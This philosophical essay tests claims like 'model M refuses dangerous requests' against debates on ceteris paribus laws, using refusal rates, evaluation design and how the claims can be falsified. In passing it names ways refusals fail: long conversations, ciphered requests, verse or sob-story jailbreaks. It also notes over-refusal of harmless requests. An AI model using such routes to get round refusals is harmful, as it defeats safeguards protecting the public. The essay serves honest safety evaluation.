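A developer who says that M refuses dangerous requests "unless the conversation is very long, or something like that" may be closer to the chemist or to Jones. Suppose a user pastes a 300-page document into a first message. Whether that is like a very long conversation depends on why M fails in long conversations. If M overlooks earlier text, as OpenAI's later account of ChatGPT implies, the document probably counts. If M relaxes limits it has already set, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes saw in Fable 5.1, it doesn't, because a first message gives M no earlier limit to relax. A developer who doesn't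 know which explanation is right can't classify the document before seeing what M does with it.

Lange also allows scientists to ignore factors that are too rare or too weak to make a law unreliable for its intended purposes. The discoverers of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, knew nothing of the forces between gas molecules, but the law was accurate enough for their purposes. Ignoring such factors is harder to justify for safety claims. A factor that affects one request in a million hardly matters to someone measuring how often M annoys its users, but it matters a good deal if that request is for help with a weapon.

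So the appeal to shared understanding works for claims that people already know a lot about. Two accounts from the 1990s are attempts to state what a hedge requires without relying on experts' judgement in this way.

### Completing the claim

The philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote about laws of psychology, such as the law that people who want something will attempt whatever action they believe is the best way to get it. He thought psychologists could not explain all the exceptions in psychological terms, but that scientists in a more basic field, such as neurology, might. Safety claims could be in a similar position, since they use words such as "dangerous" and "refuses", while some of their exceptions may have causes that only an engineer could describe.

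Many different brain states can amount to the same desire, and Fodor calls each of them a realiser of that desire. A realiser usually needs help from other conditions to produce an action. In the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives from Fodor's 1991 paper, a condition C is a completer for a realiser R and a result B if:

- R and C together are strictly sufficient for B;
- R on its own is not;
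- C on its own is not.

On the simplest proposal, "other things being equal, A leads to B" is true if every realiser of A has a completer for B.

For M, the realisers are the many texts that can express a dangerous request. Suppose the software derives its random picks from a starting number, called a seed, so that the same seed always produces the same picks. A completer for one of these texts would consist of M's weights, the rest of the input, a seed with which M refuses, and details such as how the processor rounds numbers. Any text that M has ever refused therefore has a completer, which is the set of conditions under which M refused it.

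Stephen Schiffer objected that some realisers may have no completer. *On the Schiffer-Fodor Controversy over Ceteris Paribus Psychological Laws* (Fischer Servi, 2005) explains that the prediction would then fail whenever such a brain state occurred, and on the simple proposal the law would be false even if it worked for every other realiser. The equivalent for M might be a request written in a cipher that M can read, if M never refuses such requests.

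Fodor accepted the point and weakened his proposal to let a realiser lack a completer for one law as long as it has completers for many other laws about the same state. Otherwise, he argued, it would not count as a realiser of that state. Peter Mott replied with the counterexample that, other things being equal, thirsty people eat salt. Probably no brain state that realises thirst has a completer for eating salt, but each has completers for many genuine laws about thirst, so the absurd claim is true on Fodor's weakened account. Arnold Silverberg ruled it out by also requiring that sufficiently many realisers have completers for the law in question. But he complained that "sufficiently many" is as vague as "ceteris paribus", and Earman and Roberts share his doubt.

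James Woodward's more basic objection is that completers are too easy to find. For example, the claim that all charged particles accelerate at n metres per second squared has a completer for any number n. The completer is an electric field of strength mn/q, which gives a particle of mass m and charge q that acceleration if no other force acts on it. *Ceteris paribus conditions and the interventionist account of causality* lists other examples of Woodward's, including "All human beings speak French", which a childhood in France would presumably complete. Schurz's example is that a person who looks to the right will see a kangaroo, and the completer is the presence of a kangaroo there.

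Keil, in *How the Ceteris Paribus Laws of Physics Lie*, points out that requiring completing conditions to exist is different from specifying them. A developer who says only that M refuses dangerous requests under some conditions has said almost nothing, since a very unsafe model would probably do that too. If the developer specifies the conditions, the claim no longer needs the hedge "other things being equal".

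### A cheque for every exception

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey asked for less than a full completion in advance but more than the mere existence of one. In their 1995 paper, they compared hedges to cheques. Anyone who asserts a hedged law promises to explain its exceptions, as they turn up, by factors that are independent of the law. If nobody can keep the promise, the cheque "was no good to begin with". They held that "other things being equal, Fs are Gs" has real content and is true if it meets three conditions, which in plain words are:

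1. F and G are the kinds of property that can appear in laws, and not artificial ones that a philosopher has made up.
2. Every F is either G or has an independent explanation for not being G.
3. In at least one real case, either the law helps to explain why an F is G, or an independent factor explains why an F is not.

An explanation is independent if the factor it cites also explains something else that neither follows logically from the exception nor depends on it causally. This requirement rules out excuses like Jones's. If the developer says that a long conversation "confused" M, and the only evidence is that M answered, the explanation is not independent. But suppose that in the same 12 conversations M also ignores harmless early instructions, such as a request to give distances in miles. Overlooking early messages would then explain both problems, and the developer could test for it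 without checking for refusals.

The eight failures in short chats are a harder case. If M's picks are truly random, nothing explains why M answered on those occasions and not on others, so the developer can't give the explanation they promised by adding "other things being equal". If a seed fixes the picks, the seed explains both the answer and any harmless text that the software produced from the same seed. The developer could then give such an explanation for every failure, however many there were.

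Pietroski and Rey offered their conditions as sufficient, so a claim that fails them isn't necessarily empty. Their critics looked for absurd claims that meet them. The best known, from Earman and Roberts, is "Other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity." A rubber ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains other things about it, such as how it responds to heat. The same is true of glass and wooden balls. Every exception has an independent explanation, even though being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity.

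Fischer Servi constructs a psychological version, in which Bob will get cancer if he is depressed, other things being equal. Suppose Bob stays healthy because something in his body inhibits the growth of new blood vessels. This inhibitor may also help explain facts about vascular disease, so it counts as independent. The claim about depression therefore still stands, even if depression plays no part in causing cancer.

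Schurz proved in 2001 that these cases are typical. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the result, on Pietroski and Rey's conditions "other things being equal, As are Bs" means little more than that whenever something is an A, there is an independently identifiable, deterministic cause of its being B or not being B. He calls such claims almost vacuous. They require too little, because the cause need have nothing to do with A, and also too much, because a genuinely random process has no deterministic causes.

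### "The model answers dangerous requests"

Schurz's version of the requirement treats B and not-B alike, which suggests trying the opposite claim, "Other things being equal, M answers dangerous requests." M refused 9,980 of the 10,000 requests in the test, and each refusal is an exception to this claim. But the claim mentions the same kinds of property as the original, M did answer 20 requests, and M's safety training explains every refusal.

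That explanation is independent in Pietroski and Rey's sense. The training took place before any of the refusals, and it could also explain why M turns down some harmless requests, a fault that Anthropic found in Claude Sonnet 5. The developer could confirm the explanation by sending the same requests to a copy of M saved before post-training. If training is an acceptable explanation for a refusal, someone who claims that M answers dangerous requests can explain all 9,980 refusals as exceptions.

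Fodor's account does no better. In experiments by Angell and colleagues, the smallest Llama model gave a harmful response at least once to nearly every request, but with the randomness turned off it responded harmlessly to most of them. Leaving aside the grader's mistakes, most of the requests therefore have one completer for a harmful response and another for a harmless one. Even with Silverberg's amendment, it would be hard to accept "this model responds safely" and reject "this model responds harmfully" on an account that requires completers only in sufficiently many cases.

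The claim that M answers dangerous requests is less silly than the one about spheres. Before post-training, M would probably have answered many dangerous requests, and someone could describe post-training as interfering with that tendency, much as clipping a bird's wings interferes with flying. The developer will reply that M is the trained model, so its training is part of M and can't interfere with it. That seems right, but it doesn't follow from Pietroski and Rey's three conditions, which don't specify what belongs to the system or what counts as interference.

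### Relevance and frequency

An obvious fix is to require that F be relevant to G. Fischer Servi considers one version, which accepts an explanation of an exception only if F and the interfering factor produce the exception together and neither would be enough alone. The claim about spheres fails this test, since molecular structure is enough by itself to stop a rubber ball from conducting. But she sees a serious drawback in the test, which also rules out cases that psychologists want to count as interference. A stroke, for example, can by itself stop people from pursuing their goals, whatever those goals are.

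For M, the stricter test gives the wrong results in both directions. Suppose a customer's fine-tuning removes M's refusals for every request, dangerous or not. Because it affects every request, under the test the developer could no longer cite it to explain why M answered a dangerous one. Safety training and a request that M treats as dangerous are, chance aside, enough together to produce a refusal, but neither is enough alone. So the test rejects a good excuse for "M refuses dangerous requests" and accepts the claim "M answers dangerous requests".

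A better test is whether danger makes refusal more likely. Suppose the developer pairs each dangerous request with a harmless one that is otherwise as similar as possible, and M refuses 99.8% of the dangerous requests and 3% of the harmless ones. Danger then raises the refusal rate by 96.8 percentage points and lowers the answer rate by the same amount. This supports the claim that M refuses dangerous requests and counts against the claim that it answers them.

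Earman and Roberts doubt that relevance can rescue the account. They suspect that we understand the right kind of relevance only through the idea of a law, which would make the definition circular. An experimenter can edit requests and compare two refusal rates without using the idea of a law, but the rates alone don't show that M is responding to danger. M may be responding to words such as "poison", and would then refuse a farmer who asks about rat poison and help a poisoner who phrases the request mildly. If the danger lies only in the user's intent, as with OpenAI's question about igniting fireworks, the text may contain no sign of it. A developer could also look for the mechanism that connects danger to refusal, but that moves towards reading the claim as one about a disposition.

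Relevance also isn't enough. A model that refused 10% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones would be ten times as likely to refuse a dangerous request as a harmless one. Its developer might even be able to explain each dangerous request it answered by a gap in its training. But nobody would say that such a model refuses dangerous requests.

The defender must therefore also appeal to how often the claim holds. Earman and Roberts think that when philosophers call something a *ceteris paribus* law, they generally mean that it is at least approximately true in most of its intended applications. M refused 99.8% of dangerous requests in the developer's test, so "M refuses dangerous requests" meets this standard and "M answers dangerous requests" does not. But under this standard, a hedged claim can no longer be true where most cases are exceptions, as on the island of birds with clipped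 wings. The defender must also say what the intended applications are. Long conversations were rare in the developer's test but might be the majority in a companionship app, where M would then fail more often.

If a claim only had to hold most of the time to count as a law, "Drivers in England drive on the left", another of Woodward's examples, would wrongly count as one. This mistake matters less for safety than for the philosophy of science. A pedestrian in London can rely on the claim about drivers whether or not it is a law, as long as the traffic rules stay the same.

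Earman and Roberts add a condition, taken from Mott, that a hedged claim isn't true if people can systematically produce violations of it. M appears to fail this condition, because the developer can rerun any of the 12 long conversations and usually get an answer. The developer can exclude such conversations from the claim, but first has to find out what they have in common.

Adding relevance and frequency gives the claim content. It then means that danger makes M much more likely to refuse, and that M refuses nearly all the dangerous requests it receives in its intended uses. A developer can state both without a hedge. This fits a suggestion by Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) that the role of "ceteris paribus" in scientific work is to point to more respectable claims. They also deny that anyone can test a hedged claim.

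The only content left for the hedge itself is Pietroski and Rey's promise to explain each exception. That is a real commitment for the long conversations, and the developer may be able to keep it after more work. The developer would do better not to make that promise for the eight failures in short chats.

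## Can a hedged claim be tested at all?

People can understand a claim without knowing how to test it, so Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, treat meaning and testing as separate problems. They allow that a hedged claim may be useful in science even if nobody can say exactly when it is true, and that some hedged claims seem perfectly clear. The objection they regard as decisive is that nobody can test a hedged claim. This objection would stand even if Pietroski and Rey had succeeded in giving hedged claims some content.

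### The argument

Philosophers call the further assumptions behind a test, such as that the grading software works, auxiliary hypotheses. The argument runs as follows:

1. A testable hypothesis must lead to a prediction, with the help of auxiliary hypotheses if necessary. The prediction may be statistical.
2. "Other things being equal, all Fs are Gs" leads to no prediction about any particular F, unless one of the auxiliary hypotheses is that nothing interferes.
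3. Either someone can state this assumption in a form that others can check, or nobody can.
4. If someone can, the assumption can take the place of the hedge, and the claim under test is then a strict one.
5. If nobody can, the test relies on something untestable, whereas an honest test uses only assumptions that people could in principle test.
6. So nobody can test a hedged claim as such.

The second premise does most of the work. Suppose an evaluator sends M a new dangerous request, d. From the hedged claim, ∀x((Dx ∧ ¬Ix) → Rx), all that follows about d is

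Rd ∨ Id

In words, M refuses or something interferes. An evaluator who can't check for interference therefore has no idea what to expect. Probabilities don't help either. If M always refuses when nothing interferes, then its refusal rate is at least as high as the share of dangerous requests that are free of interference:

P(R | D) ≥ 1 − P(I | D)

If interference affected at most 1% of dangerous requests, M would refuse at least 99% of them. But the hedged claim doesn't include a figure for interference, so it could be true even if M refused none of them.

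Earman and colleagues add that the other assumptions must not produce the prediction by themselves. An evaluator might assume that M will keep refusing 99.8% of requests like those in the earlier test. That assumption gives the same prediction with or without the hedged claim, so the result doesn't test that claim.

Suppose the developer says that nothing interferes when a request arrives in English, in a chat of fewer than 20 messages, with the production classifiers on. The evaluator can check these conditions, but the claim now has a definite proviso and is therefore strict. If the developer won't list conditions and says only that the test is fair as long as nothing interferes, then an answer from M shows that either the claim or the assumption that nothing interfered is false, but nobody can find out which.

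A speaker may leave provisos unlisted out of laziness, because nobody yet knows them all, or because the list would never end. Earman and colleagues think only the endless list raises a philosophical problem, since more research can remedy ignorance. M's 12 long conversations may be a case of ignorance, as the developer could still discover what they have in common. The tricks people use to get around a refusal look more like an endless list.

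### Controlling for factors that nobody can name

Nancy Cartwright replied in the same issue of the journal *Erkenntnis* that scientists test hedged claims exactly as they test unhedged ones. In her view, the hedge makes explicit that a good experiment must control for all interference, including factors not named in any known theory. She therefore denies that experimenters must be able to list the interfering factors before relying on their absence.

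Randomised experiments offer some support for this. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether earlier messages make M less likely to refuse. The evaluator takes 2,000 dangerous requests and tosses a coin for each, sending it on its own on heads and after fifty other messages on tails. The requests differ in wording, subject and ways nobody has thought of, but the coin spreads these differences evenly between the two groups, apart from random error. If M refuses clearly less often in one group, the earlier messages probably made the difference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an experimenter can use this method without knowing which other factors matter.

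The encyclopedia also lists two limits. Strictly speaking, the result holds only for the population that supplied the sample. The change under study may also have side effects. For example, a new teaching method may do better than an old one only because its novelty motivates the teachers. Similarly, fifty chatty messages make a conversation friendlier as well as longer, and either change could affect M.

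The claim about refusals has a bigger problem, because the coin balances interference between the groups but doesn't remove it. If 5% of the requests are in a cipher that defeats M's refusals, about 5% of each group will be in that cipher. This doesn't matter for a comparison, such as Anthropic's statement that Sonnet 5 refuses more reliably than Sonnet 4.6. But "M refuses dangerous requests" has an exclusive clause, which requires interference to be absent, and the coin can't ensure that.

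Physicists sometimes try to remove all interference. One of Cartwright's examples is Gravity Probe B, an experiment that put quartz gyroscopes into space to test a prediction of general relativity about how their axes would slowly turn. The experimenters had to eliminate or allow for everything else that could turn them. Earman and colleagues concede that anyone who draws a conclusion from such an experiment assumes the experimenters overlooked nothing relevant. This helps Cartwright, because tests of strict laws then depend on an assumption about interference too. But physicists can state the assumption in terms of forces and their turning effects, and then look for independent evidence that these were small. Evaluators have no comparable theory of what could make a model answer instead of refusing.

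Cartwright offers only limited support to anyone who wants to keep hedged laws. Earman, Glymour and Mitchell (2002) note in the *Editorial* to the issue that she doesn't defend laws whose hedges nobody can state precisely, and that she mainly wants to show that laws are about capacities.

### Shared understanding

Lange thinks people can check a condition without being able to write it out in full, as the chemist does when recognizing that olivine is like ruby. If so, a proviso can be tested even though no list could replace it.

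Lange argues that a proviso can never be spelled out completely. Chemists could replace "unless the compound is like ruby, or something like that" with "unless the compound is a network solid or a polymer". But to recognise a network solid, they would have to know in which respects it must be like ruby, so the new wording relies on the same background knowledge as the old. It also leaves out DNA, which the old wording covers. The proportions of the elements in DNA vary, partly because its molecules can have any length, like those of a polymer, and partly because some of its building blocks can replace others, as chromium replaces aluminium in ruby. Yet Lange does not count DNA as a network solid, because it comes in separate molecules, or strictly speaking as a polymer, because its repeated units are not identical.

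The word "jailbreak" raises a similar problem. If a developer claims that M refuses dangerous requests unless the user tries a jailbreak, the proviso is less definite than it seems, because evaluators still have to decide whether a request in verse, or one that includes a sad story about a dead grandmother, is a jailbreak or just an odd way of asking.

Earman and Roberts accept for the sake of argument that nobody can fully state the rules for using a word, but they deny that this makes every statement containing the word open-ended. A speaker who can't fully explain how to use "red" can still say that an apple is red without reserving the right to add exceptions later. Similarly, "M refuses every dangerous request that arrives in a single message in English" contains vague words but doesn't leave room for further exceptions. Lange's argument therefore shows that all wording is somewhat vague,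 but not that every claim is as open-ended as a hedged one.

Earman and Roberts also worry that hedged laws can be defended dishonestly. Astrologers can defend the claim that time of birth determines personality, other things being equal, by insisting that only qualified astrologers can tell when the connection holds. A scientific community could do much the same by quietly changing what it counts as interference whenever awkward data came in, as some critics accuse psychoanalysts of doing. Earman and Roberts see no way to rule this out unless scientists can say what a law means before they test it.

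Lange replies that people can misapply explicit wording too. Chemists who had written "polymer" into their law could all wrongly decide that DNA had always been a polymer in their sense. Critics could then object that every standard example of a polymer consists of repeated identical units. Lange argues that critics can give this kind of reason about a hedged claim just as well as about an explicit one.

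This works if critics and defenders agree on which similarities matter, but people who evaluate AI models may not agree enough. Larsen's two grading models often disagreed about which responses counted as compliance, even with the same instructions. Human experts might do better. But the developer often decides what counts as interference, and it has a product to sell and, unlike a chemist, no community of peers checking its judgment.

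Earman and Roberts later moved some way towards Lange. In a note to the 2002 paper, they say that his theory "might be exactly right" for hedged laws, as long as these are rules for drawing inferences and not descriptions of the world. "M refuses dangerous requests" would then be advice to expect a refusal. To judge whether the advice was good, a hospital would still need to know how often M refused such requests.

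### Revising the normal conditions

Glymour (2002), in *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses*, reads Earman and colleagues as complaining that no finite series of observations could settle whether a hedged claim is true. He thinks this standard for a test is too strict, because no method can guarantee a correct choice between a general claim and its negation after a finite number of observations. However often M has refused, for example, it may answer the next request. Glymour requires only that a method make no more than a finite number of mistakes and be right for ever after the last one. Computer scientists who study learning call such a method reliable in the limit.

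His inquirer, whom he calls a learner, investigates a claim of the form "normally, X" like this:

1. The learner looks at the evidence so far and states the conditions, A, that currently count as normal.
2. The learner predicts either "if A, then X" or "if A, then not X" for the next case.
3. The next case occurs, and the learner checks whether A held and whether X happened.
4. In the light of the result, the learner may keep A, change it, or switch to the opposite prediction.
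5. The learner goes back to the first step and carries on without end.

The learner verifies "normally, X" if only finitely many of the predictions are wrong or have the form "if A, then not X". The learner refutes it if only finitely many are wrong or have the form "if A, then X". On this account, "normally" resembles "here" and "now", which refer to different places and times depending on who uses them and when. A learner can keep saying "normally, M refuses" while the conditions that count as normal change.

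In each of the following four invented cases, M's developer predicts that M will refuse if conditions are normal.

| What currently counts as normal | Next dangerous request | M's response | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any conversation | After 80 messages | Answers | Wrong |
| Fewer than 50 messages | With a 300-page document | Answers | Wrong |
| Fewer than 50 messages and 100 pages | In a short chat | Refuses | Right |
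| Fewer than 50 messages and 100 pages | After 90 messages | Answers | Not wrong, as conditions weren't normal |

The last row shows how a learner could cheat. Predictions about normal conditions can't be wrong in abnormal ones, so a developer could verify the claim for any model by tightening the conditions until no request met them. Glymour admits that his definitions permit this. He also describes a fake who looks at the outcome before announcing whether conditions were normal. He replies that learners don't have to cheat, and that scientists have ordinary ways of catching those who do.

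A hedged claim is harder to test when failures happen by chance. Suppose that in short chats, which still count as normal, M answers one dangerous request in 1,200 purely by chance, roughly the rate in the developer's test. Over an endless series of requests, the prediction that M will refuse is practically certain to be wrong infinitely often, so the developer never verifies "normally, M refuses". The developer never refutes it either, because the prediction that M will answer would be wrong far more often. The same would be true of a model that failed once in a billion requests. To settle the matter, the developer would have to replace "M refuses" with a statement about M's failure rate.

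According to Glymour, outsiders can note after each case whether the current conditions gave a correct prediction, without knowing how the learner revises them. But the developer has to announce the conditions before the case occurs, in terms that outsiders can check. Each prediction is then a strict claim with a definite proviso, which is what Earman and colleagues said a testable claim would have to be. Glymour adds an explanation of how a developer can reasonably keep one general sentence while the strict claims behind it change.

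He doubts that hedged claims are only placeholders in the search for strict laws. He thinks it more likely that counterexamples lead scientists to new hedged claims. Mouse kidney cells, for instance, express their genes quite differently aboard the Space Shuttle than on the ground. Biologists could respond with one claim about what normally happens on Earth and another about what normally happens in microgravity. Similarly, M's developer could claim that M normally refuses in short chats and normally answers in conversations like the 12, once the developer can say what those conversations are like.

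Glymour regards knowledge as the first aim of inquiry and practical use as the second, so his reply is of limited use for safety claims. Learners who are reliable in the limit never know whether they have already made their last mistake. A biologist may be able to accept that uncertainty, but a hospital has to decide this year whether to buy M, and the developer will probably have replaced it by next year.

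### Taking the proviso from the data

Kowalenko (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus-Laws: A Naturalistic Account*, agrees that a hedge needs definite content to be testable, but thinks many hedges in science already have it. Readers can find that content in the statistical model the researchers used to analyse their data.

His example is research on smoking in pregnancy. Studies in Australia, Norway and Britain measured how soon newborn babies reach their fastest flow of air when breathing out, as a fraction of the whole out-breath. A low fraction can indicate obstructed airways. Mothers who smoke also differ from other mothers in ways that could affect the result, so the researchers used multiple regression, which fits an equation of the form

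Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₚXₚ + e

Here Y is the breathing measure, X₁ is the mother's smoking, the other Xs are factors such as the baby's age, and e is the error. β₁ is the estimated change in Y with smoking when the other factors in the equation stay the same. In the Australian study, Stick and Burton started with 13 factors and found that eight, including the baby's weight, had no significant effect. They put the other five into their model: smoking, the baby's age and breathing rate, a family history of asthma, and the mother's high blood pressure. The breathing measure was 0.049 lower in babies whose mothers had smoked more than ten cigarettes a day.

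Kowalenko takes the "other things" in "other things being equal, smoking lowers this measure" to be the other factors in the model. On this reading, the hedged claim means (F ∧ C) → G, where C comes from the model and neither F nor C alone is enough for G. Researchers can test it by comparing smokers and non-smokers who are alike in those factors. Absurd claims, such as the one about spheres and electricity, fail because no competent analysis of real data supports them.

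Kowalenko also answers the complaint that no model can include everything. Leaving a factor out implies that, as far as the evidence goes, it makes no difference. Hempel wrote that a prediction about a pair of stars must assume the absence of "angelic, or diabolic influences". Kowalenko replies that astronomers needn't list angels, but would have to add them if data ever showed angels moving stars.

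M's developer could fit a similar statistical model, with M's failures as the outcome and conversation length, language, subject and system prompt as the factors. So far the developer has recorded only length. Ciphers would be missing from the statistical model because nobody tried any, whereas Stick and Burton left out the baby's weight because they had checked it. Kowalenko's rule treats these two omissions alike. The difference matters in a safety claim because someone trying to get round M's refusals will try the things that nobody has tested.

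Kowalenko himself raises another difficulty, which is that different studies come with different provisos. The Norwegian researchers controlled for family income and the mother's education, and the British ones for social class and ethnic group, so it is unclear which proviso belongs to the US Surgeon General's general conclusion that smoking in pregnancy reduces babies' lung function. Combining the conditions from every study of smoking would probably produce some that contradict each other. Kowalenko says he has no satisfactory solution. The same problem arises with AI models. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers on and with them off, and since no conversation can meet both conditions, the two sets of results need two separate claims.

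Earman and colleagues would call Kowalenko's provisos "lazy", because anyone could write them out. Kowalenko objects that this classification is little use to scientists, who can rarely tell what nobody knows yet from what nobody could ever know. He may be right, but his account supports Earman and colleagues' premise that a checkable proviso can replace the hedge. They still disagree about whether the result should be called a *ceteris paribus* law, but readers of system cards don't need to settle that.

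### Correlation

A developer might give up on predicting single cases and point instead to M's refusal of 9,980 out of 10,000 dangerous requests. Such a strong connection between danger and refusal surely supports the claim that M refuses dangerous requests, other things being equal.

Earman and colleagues reply that the evidence supports a precise claim about how often model M refuses in a certain population of requests, and may support one about a wider population. But they say nobody has adequately explained why it should support a vague claim that implies nothing about what anyone will observe.

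Explaining the exceptions doesn't help either, since absurd claims such as the one about spheres can pass that test too. A strong correlation and an explanation of its exceptions are both useful to a researcher, but adding the hedged claim to them produces no new prediction.

The hospital doesn't need a law to judge what M would do if a patient asked for something dangerous tomorrow. Earman and colleagues illustrate why with a cup of water. We can say that the water would be salty if it had come from the Atlantic, because nearly all water from the Atlantic is salty and nearly all the exceptions have been purified, which this water hasn't. Similarly, the hospital can reason that M refused nearly all dangerous requests in short chats, that its repeatable failures came in long conversations, and that the patient's chat will be short. This gives the hospital grounds to expect a refusal, provided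 that its patients' requests resemble the ones in the test.

Reutlinger (2014), in *Do Statistical Laws Solve the 'Problem of Provisos'?*, argues that statistical claims still need provisos that nobody can fully list. M's overall failure rate was 0.2% in a test where 5% of the requests came in long conversations. If half of them did, the rate would be about 1.2%. The developer knows about conversation length and can allow for it, but something nobody has thought of could also change the rate. Reutlinger's objection is a good reason not to treat 0.2% as a forecast for every use of M, though the figure remains correct as a record of the test.

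John T. Roberts, one of the three authors, has since become friendlier to hedged laws. His UNC Philosophy Department page lists a paper whose title describes statements of such laws as "Perfectly in Order". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reads these statements as vague claims about frequencies, whose content depends partly on who makes them and when.

### The sentence and the findings

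If hedged claims are untestable, why do good scientists keep making them? Earman and colleagues suggest that scientists use them as shorthand. For example, an oncologist might say that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal. Asked why she doesn't say instead that smoking prevents cancer, she can answer that smokers are more likely than non-smokers to have lung cancer, and that in the laboratory certain compounds in tobacco smoke make normal cells turn cancerous at a higher rate. Both findings are precise, and other scientists can test them. Many philosophers would call them evidence for her hedged claim, but on the shorthand view the claim is just a brief and imprecise way of stating them.

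Earman and colleagues also sketch a variant in which the oncologist both asserts that such findings exist and expresses a commitment to explaining cancer in terms of smoking. She could then withdraw the sentence but still accept the findings, for instance if she came to believe that a common cause made people both smoke and get cancer.

Glymour mocks the proposal with an imagined exchange. A Russian scientist who knows only the Russian data and an oncologist who has never seen them both say that smoking causes cancer, and the Russian concludes that they agree. Glymour has Earman, Roberts and Smith reply, "No you don't." The objection is serious, because the two scientists do seem to agree about what tobacco does, even though they know different data.

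For AI models, the result that Glymour finds absurd is sometimes correct. Two developers may test their models with different requests, graders and safeguards, and then each say that their model refuses dangerous requests. They haven't reported the same thing, and a customer who assumes they have may choose the wrong model. Glymour's objection is stronger when two groups test the same model, because a developer and an outside tester can use different prompts and still agree that the model refuses.

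In a system card written on the shorthand view, the results carry the content and the general sentence stands for them. M's card would contain these entries, along with the weights, system prompt and classifiers that the developer used:

- M answered 8 of 9,500 dangerous requests in short chats and 12 of 500 in long conversations.
- In 100 reruns of each failed request, M answered each of the 8 at most twice and each of the 12 more than 60 times.
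- The developer does not yet know what the 12 conversations have in common.

"M refuses dangerous requests" could then serve as the heading for the entries. Anyone testing the claim would test the entries, and anyone who saw it in an advertisement could look them up. If the developer withheld the entries, as Anthropic did with key parts of its risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, outsiders would have only the heading.

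A heading can also mislead even when every entry under it is true. If the developer discovers that M reacts to words such as "poison" and not to danger, the counts are still correct, but the developer should withdraw the heading. It is hard to explain why if the heading only restates the counts. The variant explains it more easily, because it lets the oncologist give up her sentence and keep her findings.

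The card's entries describe past tests, but a customer wants to know what M will do next. To tell the customer, the developer has to add an entry listing the uses in which they expect M to behave as it did in the tests. Unlike the other entries, this one is a prediction, so M's later behaviour can be evidence against it.

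## What would refute the claim that a model refuses dangerous requests?

M's later behaviour can count against the developer's prediction only if somebody has said what behaviour would count against it. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) attributes to Karl Popper the view that intellectual honesty means specifying exactly when one would give up a position. Mowshowitz wanted something like this from Anthropic when he asked what test result would have counted as reaching the CB-2 threshold.

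The arguments about provisos suggest four conditions. The claim that M refuses dangerous requests, other things being equal, should count as refuted if any of these is true:

- M fails more often than the developer's allowance for chance, and nobody can find an independent factor that explains the failures.
- The developer blames a particular factor, and a new test of that explanation goes against it.
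- Exceptions are common in the use for which the developer made the claim, even if the developer can explain them all.
- The developer adds an exclusion after each failure, and the additions never lead to a correct new prediction.

### Failures that nobody can explain

An open-ended claim can still have clear counterexamples. Lange gives the example that only aristocrats were commissioned officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless the man was an aristocrat's protégé, or somebody committed fraud, or he had shown special gallantry as an ordinary sailor, or something like that. A historian would refute this claim by finding an officer who was a butcher's son and had no patron, genuine papers and an unremarkable record.

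One unexplained failure can't refute the claim about M in this way, because M sometimes fails by chance. So the developer has to state how many failures to allow for chance, such as 8 in 9,500 short chats, and only failures beyond that number need an explanation.

Nobody can prove that no explanation exists, though, so the developer can always say that it hasn't found the interfering factor yet. Pietroski and Rey held that anyone who asserts a hedged claim must give an independent explanation of its exceptions, and a customer can reasonably set a deadline for that explanation. If the developer finds the factor after the deadline, it can make a narrower claim.

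Scientists sometimes revive a refuted claim. The chemist William Prout suggested in 1815 that every element's atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute him, until physicists discovered about a century later that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights near 35 and 37. Lakatos mentions this history as a reason not to treat refutations as final, but nobody's safety depended on Prout's theory in the meantime.

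A developer can also blame the measurement. Lakatos imagines radio astronomers whose measurements of satellites around a distant star conflict with the theory of gravity. They could reject either that theory or the theory of radio-optics on which their telescope depends, and the measurements alone don't show which to reject. When a grading model marks one of M's responses as harmful, the developer can similarly blame either M or the grader. The developer and the evaluator should agree before the test whose judgment of a disputed response will be final, because afterwards the developer has a motive to prefer the more lenient one.

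### Testing the excuse

Jones, the runner in Lange's example, made exceptions for a muddy track and an injured leg before he resorted to one for the third Sunday in March. An official could have checked the track and the leg before the race.

Jones could still make his Sunday excuse legitimate by accepting that it implies he can run a four-minute mile on any other dry day when he is fit. If he tries on such a day and fails again, his explanation is wrong and he has no defence left for his claim.

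Scientists can keep making excuses for much longer than Jones. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos imagines a physicist, working before Einstein, who finds that a small planet strays from the path he calculated using Newton's laws. The physicist suggests that an unknown planet is pulling on it. Astronomers spend three years building a bigger telescope and see nothing. He suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the unknown planet, but a satellite finds no cloud, so he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Newtonians don't count these failures as defeats for the theory, though they would have celebrated any of the discoveries as a victory.

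Lakatos concludes that in such cases the evidence can refute only the theory together with its *ceteris paribus* clause, so scientists can always keep the theory by replacing the clause. Physicists lose little by doing so, because Newton's laws are useful for much more than predicting the path of one small planet. But a customer who buys M relies on the claim and its proviso together. If the developer excludes long conversations from the claim and M then answers dangerous requests in short chats, the customer hasn't received what the developer promised, whichever part was wrong.

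This doesn't mean that all repairs are bad. Lakatos proposed judging a series of repairs over time, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes as a radical revision of Popper's criterion for separating science from non-science. A series is progressive if the repaired theory makes new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if each repair only accommodates known facts.

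When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place. He tried the same explanation for Mercury, proposing a planet inside its orbit, but nobody ever found one. Even then, as Lakatos points out, physicists didn't reject Newton's theory over Mercury until Einstein offered a better one. Lakatos thinks they were right, because a refutation shows that a theory needs revising but isn't enough reason to abandon it. A safety claim is different, because a hospital can stop relying on M's refusals without having a better theory of why M refuses.

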